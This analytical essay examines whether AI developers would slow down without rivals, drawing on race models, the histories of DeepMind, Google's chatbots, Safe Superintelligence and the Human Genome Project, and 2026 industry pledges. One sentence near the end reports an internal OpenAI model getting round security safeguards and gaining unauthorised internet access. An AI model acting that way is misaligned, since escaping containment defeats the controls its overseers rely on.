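Suppose AGI would take two years on average if the whole industry put all its resources into speed, and four years if it put in half. The chance that AGI brings disaster is half the share of resources that its developer puts into speed. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the others get 0, but in a disaster everyone gets −1. The firms divide a fixed total of resources equally, and all discount the future at 5% a year. Each firm chooses the share to put into speed that is best for it, given what the others do.

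| Number of firms | Share of resources put into speed | Average years to AGI | Chance of disaster | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 8.6 | 12% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 43% | 4.7 | 21% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.0 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 54% | 3.7 | 27% | −0.08 |

The critical number of firms in this example is three. With a fourth, each firm expects to lose from AGI's arrival but still races.

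Removing one firm out of four delays AGI by about four months, while removing the last rival delays it by almost four years. If the real industry is anything like this, removing only the foreign companies would hardly slow the American ones, because several of them would remain.

The lone firm hurries only because it discounts the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it would take 16 years on average to build AGI, and at 20% it would take 5.7. It would need a rate of about 63% to move as fast as two firms do at 5%.

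If the lone firm had twice the resources, it would reach AGI in 5.6 years instead of 8.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 12% to 9%, because it could spend more on both speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also finds that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but that they lower the risk when there are few firms and raise it when the number of firms passes a critical level. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, policies might therefore combine limits on the number of competitors with financial support for those that remain. A well-funded monopolist would be slower than a group of rivals but might still build AGI quickly.

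Polborn, the third author, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In the model of *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and the least restricted developer determines the chance of catastrophe for everyone. A lone developer stops at the loosest level that is completely safe, because going further would add risk and gain it nothing.

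With *N* developers, the pressure to loosen is proportional to (*N* − 1)π / [*N*(*N* + π)], where π is the value of winning compared with the harm of a catastrophe. If π is 0.5, the pressure is 0.10 for two developers and 0.083 for four. The pressure is highest with two developers in this case, because with many rivals a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Merging four developers into two might therefore increase the danger. The two papers disagree about how much a third or fourth developer matters, but in both a single developer behaves very differently from two.

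### How impatient a lone developer would have to be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model that does include calendar time. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capabilities research. Going slower gives safety research more time but delays the profits.

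A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard by enough. Hazard here means the danger of a catastrophe added up over the whole period, so a cut of 1% is worth roughly one percentage point when the danger is small. Gan's formula for the smallest acceptable reduction is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term includes *N* because each company ignores the harm that its research does to the others. With three companies, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is 8.3% a month.

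With one company, the second term disappears and only *r* is left, so a month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25%. In Gan's main example, three companies get through the period in 18 months and two take about 28. A lone company would choose the same 69 months as companies bound by a common rule.

Removing the prize for speed would have a slightly different effect from removing the rivals. Three companies that no longer competed for the prize but still ignored the harm they caused each other would take 55 months. If they instead competed for the prize but counted all the harm from their own research, they would put 3.1% of their computing into capabilities, compared with 50% in the race and 0.06% under a common rule.

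The 69 months should not be taken literally. The example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and at 25% Gan's formulas give about 48 months. A company that put 0.06% of its computing power into capabilities would have to find something to do with the rest, and the model does not count what the company would earn from customers. The model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months however slowly the company goes, so after 69 months the company would have almost 3,000 times as much. Investors would be unlikely to pay for that much growth if the company was in no hurry.

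The model is more useful for working out how impatient a lone company would have to be to continue at the speed of the three-company race. The company's discount rate would have to be at least as high as the reduction in hazard from another month's delay.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Hazard removed by one more month of delay | Yearly discount rate at which a lone company would keep racing |
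|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | about 100% |
| 25% | 1.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.63% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 0.31% | 3.7% |

Investors in risky technology companies often want returns of 20% a year or more. A lone developer that used that rate would race even at a 25% chance of catastrophe, as if it had two rivals. At a 10% chance, even investors who accept the lower returns of a much safer business might want it to race. Concern for the people who die during a delay adds much less, at most 0.06% a month, and that assumes AGI would prevent every death. Added to Gan's 0.25%, this is just enough to keep a lone company racing when the chance of catastrophe is 5%.

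A lone developer would also not have to choose between fast and slow research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan describes an alternative called learn-then-replay, in which a company first puts all its computing into safety and then develops AI at full speed. Rivals might overtake a company during the first stage, but a lone developer could spend as long on it as its owners allowed.

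### When progress pays along the way

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that earn profits continuously, instead of assuming that developers want only the final prize. These profits grow as the companies' AI improves. Safety improves at a fixed speed, slower than the top speed at which companies can improve their AI. While the best AI is ahead of safety, a disaster can end all profits at any moment.

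The model has two companies, but it also works for one. Suppose a company's profits grow by 10% a year if it develops AI at full speed, and that it could go half as fast without risk. Going at full speed then adds 5 percentage points a year to its profit growth. If going faster than is safe carries a constant yearly chance of disaster, a lone company should go at full speed when that chance is below 5%. So a company with no rival, and no prize for finishing first, might still go as fast as it could.

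Rivals can reduce what companies gain from progress. If each company's progress raises its own profits by 10% a year but lowers the other's by 6%, two equally advanced companies gain only 4% when both go at full speed. Racing together is worth 2 points a year more than going at the safe speed together, so if the chance of disaster is above 2%, both would be better off going slowly. Fudenberg and Koh find that both may go slowly even without a government, because each knows that if it raced, the other would too.

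That seems to make a monopolist more eager than two cooperating rivals, though some of the 10% probably comes from winning the rival's customers, which a monopolist cannot do. Its profits might grow by only 4%, in which case it would race only if the yearly chance of disaster were below 2%. As with the replacement effect, its eagerness depends on how much more customers would pay a company they could not leave.

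### Would investors still pay?

Companies do not report how much less they would spend without rivals. But we can distinguish two reasons an investor might fund AGI: the revenue it would bring in even without rivals, and the fear that someone else will get that revenue.

*The AGI Windfall Mirage* illustrates the expected revenue with the share-sale filing of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In it, SpaceX estimates that the market it hopes to serve is worth $28.5 trillion a year, including about $23 trillion for business applications. The world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on information technology and software, so most of the rest would have to come from doing work that companies now pay office staff to do.

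If a lone developer's yearly profit were just 1% of that $23 trillion, AGI would earn it $230 billion a year. If AGI were six years away and the company could bring it forward to five, the extra year of profit would be worth about $140 billion today, at a discount rate of 10%. The company could spend $100 billion on going faster and still come out ahead, even with no competitors. If the profit were a tenth as large, the extra year would be worth about $14 billion, too little to justify spending $100 billion.

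The figures in a filing meant to sell shares are likely to be optimistic. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* argues that there is no windfall for the first company to reach AGI, and blames the belief in one partly on overspending and inflated share prices. But there is less reason to doubt the windfall if the developer has no competitors. When a competitor can match a model within months, customers can switch and prices fall. Without that threat, a company could keep its prices high for years. It would no longer fear losing to a rival, but its expected profits would be larger and more certain, which is usually what investors want before they commit money.

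Fear of being left behind probably also drives much of the spending. Suppose three equally good companies are competing for a prize worth $600 billion, and an extra $50 billion would raise one company's chance of winning from a third to a half. That would add $100 billion to its expected winnings, so its investors should pay. But the other two companies' investors reason the same way, so the three companies spend an extra $150 billion in total and each one's chance returns to a third. A lone company would have no reason to spend the extra money unless it brought AGI sooner or made it more profitable.

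Some investors might welcome a halt to developing more capable models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best pitch to investors. A company that sells its existing models at a profit may look like a better investment than one that spends the profit on training the next. A lone developer's shareholders could therefore press it to do less research and serve more customers, at least if they thought AGI was far off or doubted it would be profitable.

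Lenders would press a developer to put serving customers ahead of research. A company that has borrowed to buy chips has to make its repayments whether or not it has rivals, and the chips lose value every year, so it has a reason to keep them in use. Serving customers would do that and bring in money sooner than research would.

Investors would also have less influence over a company that could pay for research from its own profits. Whoever controlled it could spend those profits on reaching AGI sooner, even if shareholders preferred a dividend.

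## How fast projects moved when they had few rivals

The race models mostly predict that a lone developer would be slow or careful, but many of their numbers are invented, and no AI company has ever been sure that it had no rivals. The closest real cases are projects whose rivals were few, far behind or deliberately ignored. DeepMind in its early years, Google before ChatGPT and Safe Superintelligence since 2024 all fit that description to some extent. Outside AI, the Human Genome Project worked for eight years without a serious rival and then suddenly got one.

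### DeepMind's first five years

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They planned to solve intelligence, by which they meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis recalled that this plan confused investors (McDowell, 2026). He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that only a few dozen people were working on AI properly, and that most of them were friends. He expected DeepMind to have the field to itself "for about four or five years" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*).

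The founders started with a couple of million dollars and took no salary. They tried to build a program that could learn the video game Pong from only the screen's pixels. For months it could not win a point, and Hassabis wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. He says this period felt like six months but may have been two. Then the program won a point, and before long it won whole games. In December 2013 the company showed its system playing another game, Breakout, at a conference. Its Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion in October 2015. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, which many experts had thought was a decade away.

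So the research moved quickly, but on a tiny scale. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Business Insider reported that the startup had 50 to 75 employees, had raised $50 million and had $23 million in cash. If those figures are right, DeepMind had spent at most $27 million in about three years, or $9 million a year. Brockman thought OpenAI could use up to $150 million in 2018, about seventeen times that annual rate.

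DeepMind had so little money partly because it had few rivals, at a time when most investors did not yet believe in AGI. Peter Thiel, who did, invested in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would, and stopped in late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. DeepMind was already competing for staff with Google and Facebook, which wanted the same specialists for products such as image search, and salaries rose. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) describes DeepMind as having one of the largest groups of these specialists anywhere. Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it, according to another *Book Review* of the biography.

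Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google for $400 million to $500 million, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality. He wanted computing power from Google. By his count, DeepMind grew from about 100 people at the sale to more than 700 in late 2017, as Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff* reports. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018, according to its accounts. Albergotti writes that for years it was under no pressure to contribute to Google's profits.

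A rich owner was therefore willing to spend hundreds of millions of pounds a year on an AGI laboratory whose only obvious rival, OpenAI, was smaller and poorer. That was more than it took just to keep the project going, though still far less than developers spend now. DeepMind probably could not have made good use of $10 billion in 2011, when its program could not yet move a bat towards a ball. Some of the apparent slowness came from immature methods, which would have held back a crowded field too.

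Hassabis does not seem to have needed a competitor to work hard. He told Fortune that he works a normal day and then a second one from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. He also said at Stanford that if DeepMind had failed, he would have found a way to keep working on AI at a university, where he would presumably have worked the same hours with far fewer computers.

DeepMind had no product to release in these years, and its website was a single page. Its main safety measure was an ethics and safety board, which its founders had pressed Google to accept. The board met at SpaceX in 2015 with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman present, and both men then backed OpenAI. Mallaby's biography describes Hassabis as furious that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and used them to double-cross him. If that account is fair, a board meant to make a lone leader safer also helped create its competitor.

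### Google's unreleased chatbots

In June 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. For the next five years Google was among the leaders in building language models. BERT, published in October 2018, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. PaLM, published in April 2022, had 540 billion, roughly 1,600 times as many. OpenAI was using the same design, and its GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, was larger than any language model Google had described by then. But OpenAI offered GPT-3 mainly to software developers, and Google lost no noticeable business to it.

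Google moved much more slowly in giving the public its chatbots.

| Google model | Announced | Open to the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | January 2020 | Never | – |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard | 22 months |
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | May 2023, in Bard | None |
| Gemini Pro | December 2023 | December 2023, in Bard | None |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | February 2024 | 2 months |

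OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the second and third rows. (Small groups of Americans had been able to try LaMDA since that August.)

Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. CNBC reported Dean as saying that a small start-up could risk giving wrong answers more easily than Google could, and Gizmodo wrote that smaller firms had little to lose. Chatbots might also have reduced Google's revenue from search advertising, which would be another example of the replacement effect, though executives had less reason to mention this.

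Hassabis gives a humbler explanation in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. He told Abram that Google had "fairly equivalent systems at the time", but the people building them were so aware of the flaws that they did not realise how useful others would find them. He says ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI too.

### After ChatGPT

About a week after that staff meeting, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". CNBC soon reported that product teams were testing chatbots and a new search page. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. Two days later, its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. Mollman (2023) reports that at a staff meeting in March, employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans. Bard opened to the public on 21 March, sixteen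 weeks after ChatGPT did.

Google's release of Bard after ChatGPT came out is the best evidence from any AI company of how a rival affects release dates, because so little else had changed. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had announced almost two years earlier. Bard still made things up, and Google still had a reputation to lose. A developer with a famous brand and no rivals might well hold back a flawed chatbot for years.

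However, besides giving Google a competitor, ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot despite its mistakes, which a company without rivals would also want to know. Google could have learned this by releasing LaMDA in 2021, but it chose not to. Because it learned of the demand from a competitor's product, it is impossible to say how much of its hurry came from fear of competition and how much from seeing a market.

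Google also changed how it checked its products. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal plan to speed up reviews and reconsider how much risk to accept. In April Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard not ready, though Google said responsible AI was still a priority. Competition had shortened Google's release delays from years to months, but the company still held back Gemini Ultra, its most capable model, for two months at the end of the year, saying it was completing safety checks.

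Alphabet took longer to raise its spending. Its capital spending, most of it on data centres and the machines in them, was about $25 billion in both 2018 and 2021. It was $31 billion in 2022 and only $32 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, then rose to $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. These totals exaggerate how much the race added to research, because they include offices and the extra computers Google needed by then to serve its users. But spending had stayed roughly flat for years after the company invented the transformer, even though it expected AI to transform the world.

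In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. Five months after ChatGPT's launch, he told Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft were threatening Google.

According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI may have hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. If so, at least two companies abandoned their caution partly because OpenAI misjudged what Anthropic was about to do, much as Hill and Stein's biologists overestimated their chance of being scooped.

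All three companies were American and Chinese chatbots had little influence on these events, so removing only foreign competitors in 2022 would have left the whole sequence intact. The reviewer makes a similar point about the founding of OpenAI, and suspects that people cite China to justify a competition they want for less noble reasons.

### Hassabis's CERN

Hassabis told the *Guardian* in 2025 that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and done more things like AlphaFold, perhaps even cured cancer. At Stanford in 2026 he said he would have built AGI in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN", where the best scientists could criticise one another's ideas and test each step. CERN is a European particle physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. He said AGI would have come "maybe 10 years later", and he told Abram that it might have taken one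 or two decades longer. In the meantime, the laboratory would have released specialised systems for medicine and energy, so people would have had some of the benefits.

These remarks imply a large slowdown. Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030, so his hypothetical laboratory would have reached it between 2040 and 2050. If it had taken over when ChatGPT appeared, at the end of 2022, it would have needed roughly 17 to 27 years, compared with the seven he expects with competition. That is between a quarter and two-fifths of the present pace, slower than the 65% to 80% suggested by Hill and Stein's work on biologists. The comparison is loose because he was giving round numbers in conversation, but CERN's own record makes those numbers seem plausible. Its council approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and the first protons went round it in 2008.

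It is easy for Hassabis to say this now that nobody can take him up on it. According to Ahmed, he also likes nothing better than a commercial battle and responded to ChatGPT by saying "This is war". Even when he describes his ideal to Abram, he lists benefits of the race: faster progress, public access to AI only three to six months behind the laboratories, and testing by millions of users, which no company could do in-house.

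But the idea is not hindsight, because Hassabis had long hoped to gather the best AI researchers in a single team at a secluded site, according to the LessWrong review. OpenAI's founding ended that hope. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. He also seems to favour slower progress whether or not his company is losing. In January 2026, when Albergotti thought Google was pulling ahead, Hassabis said it might be a good thing that AI was not advancing faster. He praised the CERN model between then and August. By August, Google's next flagship model was months late, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

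Hassabis would still have been at or near the head of his secluded team. The reviewer says Hassabis identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* whom the military trains for a decisive battle. A person can sincerely want a slow, careful project and also want to lead it. Hassabis, Musk and Altman could not all have led it, and it probably would not have stayed the only project for long.

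In August 2026 Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and gave up day-to-day management. Dean left Google at the same time to co-found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. Dean told the *New York Times* that being outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely financial. In 2022 he had explained Google's slowness by contrasting it with a small start-up.

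### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They announced that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and only product, and that it would sell nothing before then. They said this would protect the company's safety work and its progress from short-term commercial pressure. But they also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

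The founders wanted to avoid competing for customers while still building the technology quickly. They have rivals in developing superintelligence, including every frontier developer, and that may be why they want speed. We can therefore learn from their choice what happens when a developer gives up product competition but still has rivals.

As a result, the company needs very few people. By the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion with a staff of roughly 20. DeepMind, with several times as many employees, had raised perhaps $50 million in its first three years, a sixtieth as much. Investors put in so much more because they had watched OpenAI and Anthropic become enormously valuable and wanted a share in whatever Sutskever built, not because they had become that much more patient since 2010. So a laboratory that stays out of the product race can still be funded by money that the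 race attracted.

In its first eighteen months, Safe Superintelligence released no model and published almost nothing about its research, so outsiders cannot tell whether its researchers are making rapid progress in private, as the founders intended, or are stuck. A company with customers, by contrast, has to reveal something about its pace every few months.

Safe Superintelligence also faced pressure from other developers. Meta tried to buy it in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired its chief executive, Gross. Sutskever then became chief executive himself.

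In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change. He still saw the appeal of a company that could focus on research without daily market pressure. But he said superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he now saw value in letting people see powerful AI in use rather than only read about it. He added that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would have to release it gradually.

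His two reasons for releasing something earlier were the length of the project and how society learns. Both would apply even to a developer with no rivals, which might therefore release models before they were finished.

### The Human Genome Project before and after Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort, led by the United States, to read the three billion letters of human DNA. It had fifteen years and a budget of about $3 billion. Its scientists were curious and expected the result to help medicine, but they had no competitor trying to read the whole genome. They worked methodically, first mapping the chromosomes, then cutting the DNA into large pieces of known position, and then sequencing the pieces one by one to a standard of one error in 10,000 letters. By early 1998, more than halfway through the schedule, they had finished less than a tenth of the sequence.

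In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the leading maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for no more than about $300 million. Venter planned to skip the mapping stage, break the whole genome into fragments at once and use computers to put them back in order. Within days the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that funded much of the public genome project, roughly doubled its support. The public project's leaders then changed their targets twice in ten months.

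| | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1990 | None | 2005 |
| Plan of September 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| Plan of March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

When Celera appeared, the public project had about 88 months left on its original schedule. It finished in 59, a third less. The biologists in Hill and Stein's experiment planned to cut their time by almost the same share when they expected a rival. The match may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that projects without rivals move about two-thirds as fast as projects with them.

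Competition affected the rough draft more than the finished sequence. The public project had never planned to publish a draft, but it produced one in about two years. Its coverage of the genome rose from about 10% to more than 90% in some fifteen months. The draft had around 150,000 gaps, and the scientists spent almost three more years closing most of them. Like Google, the project responded to a competitor mainly by releasing unfinished work.

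Part of the acceleration came from better machines. The manufacturer that backed Celera also sold its new automated sequencers to the public laboratories, which would have bought them even without a rival. The project had also spent its early years making maps and reducing the cost of sequencing, and had always planned to do most of the reading later. It is therefore misleading to compare the first eight years, when it read a tenth of the genome, with the fifteen months in which it read most of the rest. But a project that had finished so little by 1998 might have missed its 2005 target without Celera, in which case the competition saved more than 29 months.

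The project had received proposals for faster sequencing before 1998, but it kept to its careful approach until someone else took a faster one. In late 1994, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran two of the leading sequencing centres, proposed reading the genome more quickly, at lower accuracy, and finishing by 2001. The funders did not adopt the plan. In 1997, two other scientists proposed something close to Venter's method, and the project turned that down too.

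The public scientists also had a reason to hurry besides prestige. They had agreed in 1996 to publish their data within a day, whereas Celera planned to charge for access and patent some genes. If Venter had promised to release everything immediately, many of them might have welcomed the help. Celera alarmed them because its plans conflicted with their mission, just as OpenAI's founders feared a Google victory because of what they thought Google would do with AGI. People with such motives would feel much less urgency if a distrusted rival disappeared, but they might also feel less if the rival made a binding promise to share.

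Celera dropped out of the race before the end. Venter left in January 2002 as the company turned to developing drugs, and it never tried to close the remaining gaps. The public project had no serious competitor for the finished sequence, but it didn't return to its old timetable. It finished eight months before the 2003 deadline and under its original budget. By then it had hundreds of fast machines, people who knew how to run them and a date that its leaders had announced publicly.

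## Statements that developers would slow down if rivals did

No one can test how fast a developer would go without rivals, but several developers have said what they would do. If they are moving fast only because of competition, they should accept any slowdown that binds their rivals equally. Their leaders have said something close to this since 2018.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In OpenAI's April 2018 charter, its leaders worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. They promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, they would stop competing with it and start helping. They would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

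OpenAI was offering to stop competing and work with another laboratory, which is not quite the same as offering to slow down. A developer that mainly wanted AGI soon could easily keep this promise, even though one that mainly wanted to be first could not, because two laboratories working together might finish earlier than either would alone.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether the trigger has occurred. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, and by December Anthropic's model ranked first among public releases on Raschka's index. If Altman believed that forecast and trusted Anthropic's commitment to safety, the charter would give him a reason to stop competing with it. OpenAI has kept competing. Altman may think that AGI is further off, that Anthropic isn't the kind of project the charter describes, or that the two companies are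 too close for either to count as ahead. Because OpenAI could give any of these reasons for not stopping, it risked little by making the promise, although it had no outside shareholders to impress at the time.

### "Between me and Demis"

Amodei and Hassabis discussed a slowdown at Davos in January 2026. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis puts AGI five to ten years away. He says a slightly slower pace than that might be good, so that society could get it right, but that it would require some coordination. Amodei, who expected AGI much sooner, says he prefers Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, tells him he could just slow down. He replies that he can't, because "geopolitical adversaries" are building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He says that if the United States stopped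 selling advanced chips to China, this would become a question of "competition between me and Demis", which he is very confident they could work out.

Taken literally, this is a wish to go at a fifth of the speed, taking five or ten years instead of one or two. That is slower even than the CERN-like laboratory that Hassabis says he would have preferred. It is also a claim that American companies could agree to slow down if China were out of the way, even though they would still have each other as rivals.

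The pair he chose makes that sound easier than it would be. Altman and Musk were not on the stage, and a pact between Anthropic and Google alone would have let OpenAI and xAI overtake them both. Amodei had left OpenAI after years of conflict with people who still run it. Hassabis told the same audience that Google DeepMind had recovered the intensity of a start-up and was getting used to shipping models faster and faster. He may sincerely have wanted the race to slow down while also enjoying his progress in it.

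### What 1,386 employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, Sutskever, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control. They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

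The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, so a researcher who wanted full speed for the next two years could have signed. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give the world much-needed time, but that nobody is willing to stop alone. Sutskever wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version of it could make things worse.

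John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Whether common knowledge helps depends on what the developers want. It does not help in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, because each side gets 4 if it races while the other goes slowly, but only 3 if both go slowly.

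Suppose instead that a developer prefers a joint slowdown. It values going slowly together at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2 and being left behind at 0. If it thinks the other side will go slowly with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from going slowly and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from racing. It should therefore go slowly if *q* is above two-thirds. Developers with these preferences need only enough reassurance that the other side will go slowly too. They don't need somebody to enforce the deal, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

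Robert O'Callahan, one of the signatories, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes the signatories he knows are all sincere. He may well be right, but most signatories do not decide how fast their companies develop AI, and those companies employ thousands of people who did not sign.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each of its three steps depends on more people than the one before.

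| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get ongoing access like an employee's and check that a company keeps its safety commitments | One company |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult |
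| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's | Rival governments |

Anthropic committed itself only to the step that needed nobody else's consent, which was to host evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Their presence does not slow development, but they could confirm a slowdown if one happened. Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

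He also limited how far the democracies should slow down on their own. In a passage quoted in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), he wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over authoritarian regimes, Chinese projects would pull ahead. American companies with a three-month lead could work at half speed for six months before Chinese companies at full speed caught up. With a lead of 18 months, the middle of the range in Anthropic's policy paper, they could do so for three years. The slowdown could last longer if Chinese companies make part of their progress by copying American models, because they would then slow down too.

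The other leaders responded within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier," promised to admit evaluators as well, and said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his post in full. None of the leaders specified a speed, so they could have had very different slowdowns in mind, such as 10% or 80%.

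### What the developers did next

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to go slower, because even a company in a great hurry would want to fix that problem before training a stronger model.

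Anthropic's delay is better evidence, since Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The company put off the initial training of its next model until at least January, and may wait longer, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up half of it. But the delay slows development only slightly. A model that would have taken 52 weeks would take 58, which is about 90% of the original speed.

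In his November essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. He wants Congress to go further and require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on self-improvement. His last proposal would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

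Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's position the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, and a rule that developers must show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of setting no limits at all. That seems a little harsh, but the proposed limits have no numbers attached, and they can't slow anyone down until they do.

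Altman and Brockman also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Most of their reasons, such as new treatments and scientific discoveries, would still apply if OpenAI had no rivals. They defend competition too, saying it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Their remedy for a dangerous race is a common set of rules under which companies would keep competing.

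Both companies also made a promise that does not depend on rivals. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop". If they mean this, there is some level of danger at which each would let a rival win, though neither has said what that level is.

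Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. By 28 September OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) lists these among models that seem to beat their makers' previous best results. By early December Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2. The September releases reveal little about whether the pledges were sincere, because a company cannot train a major model in two weeks, so the developers must have done most of that work before 12 September. Pacing also does not mean stopping, so it is hard to say which releases would have broken Amodei's promise.

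### The case that rivals are an excuse

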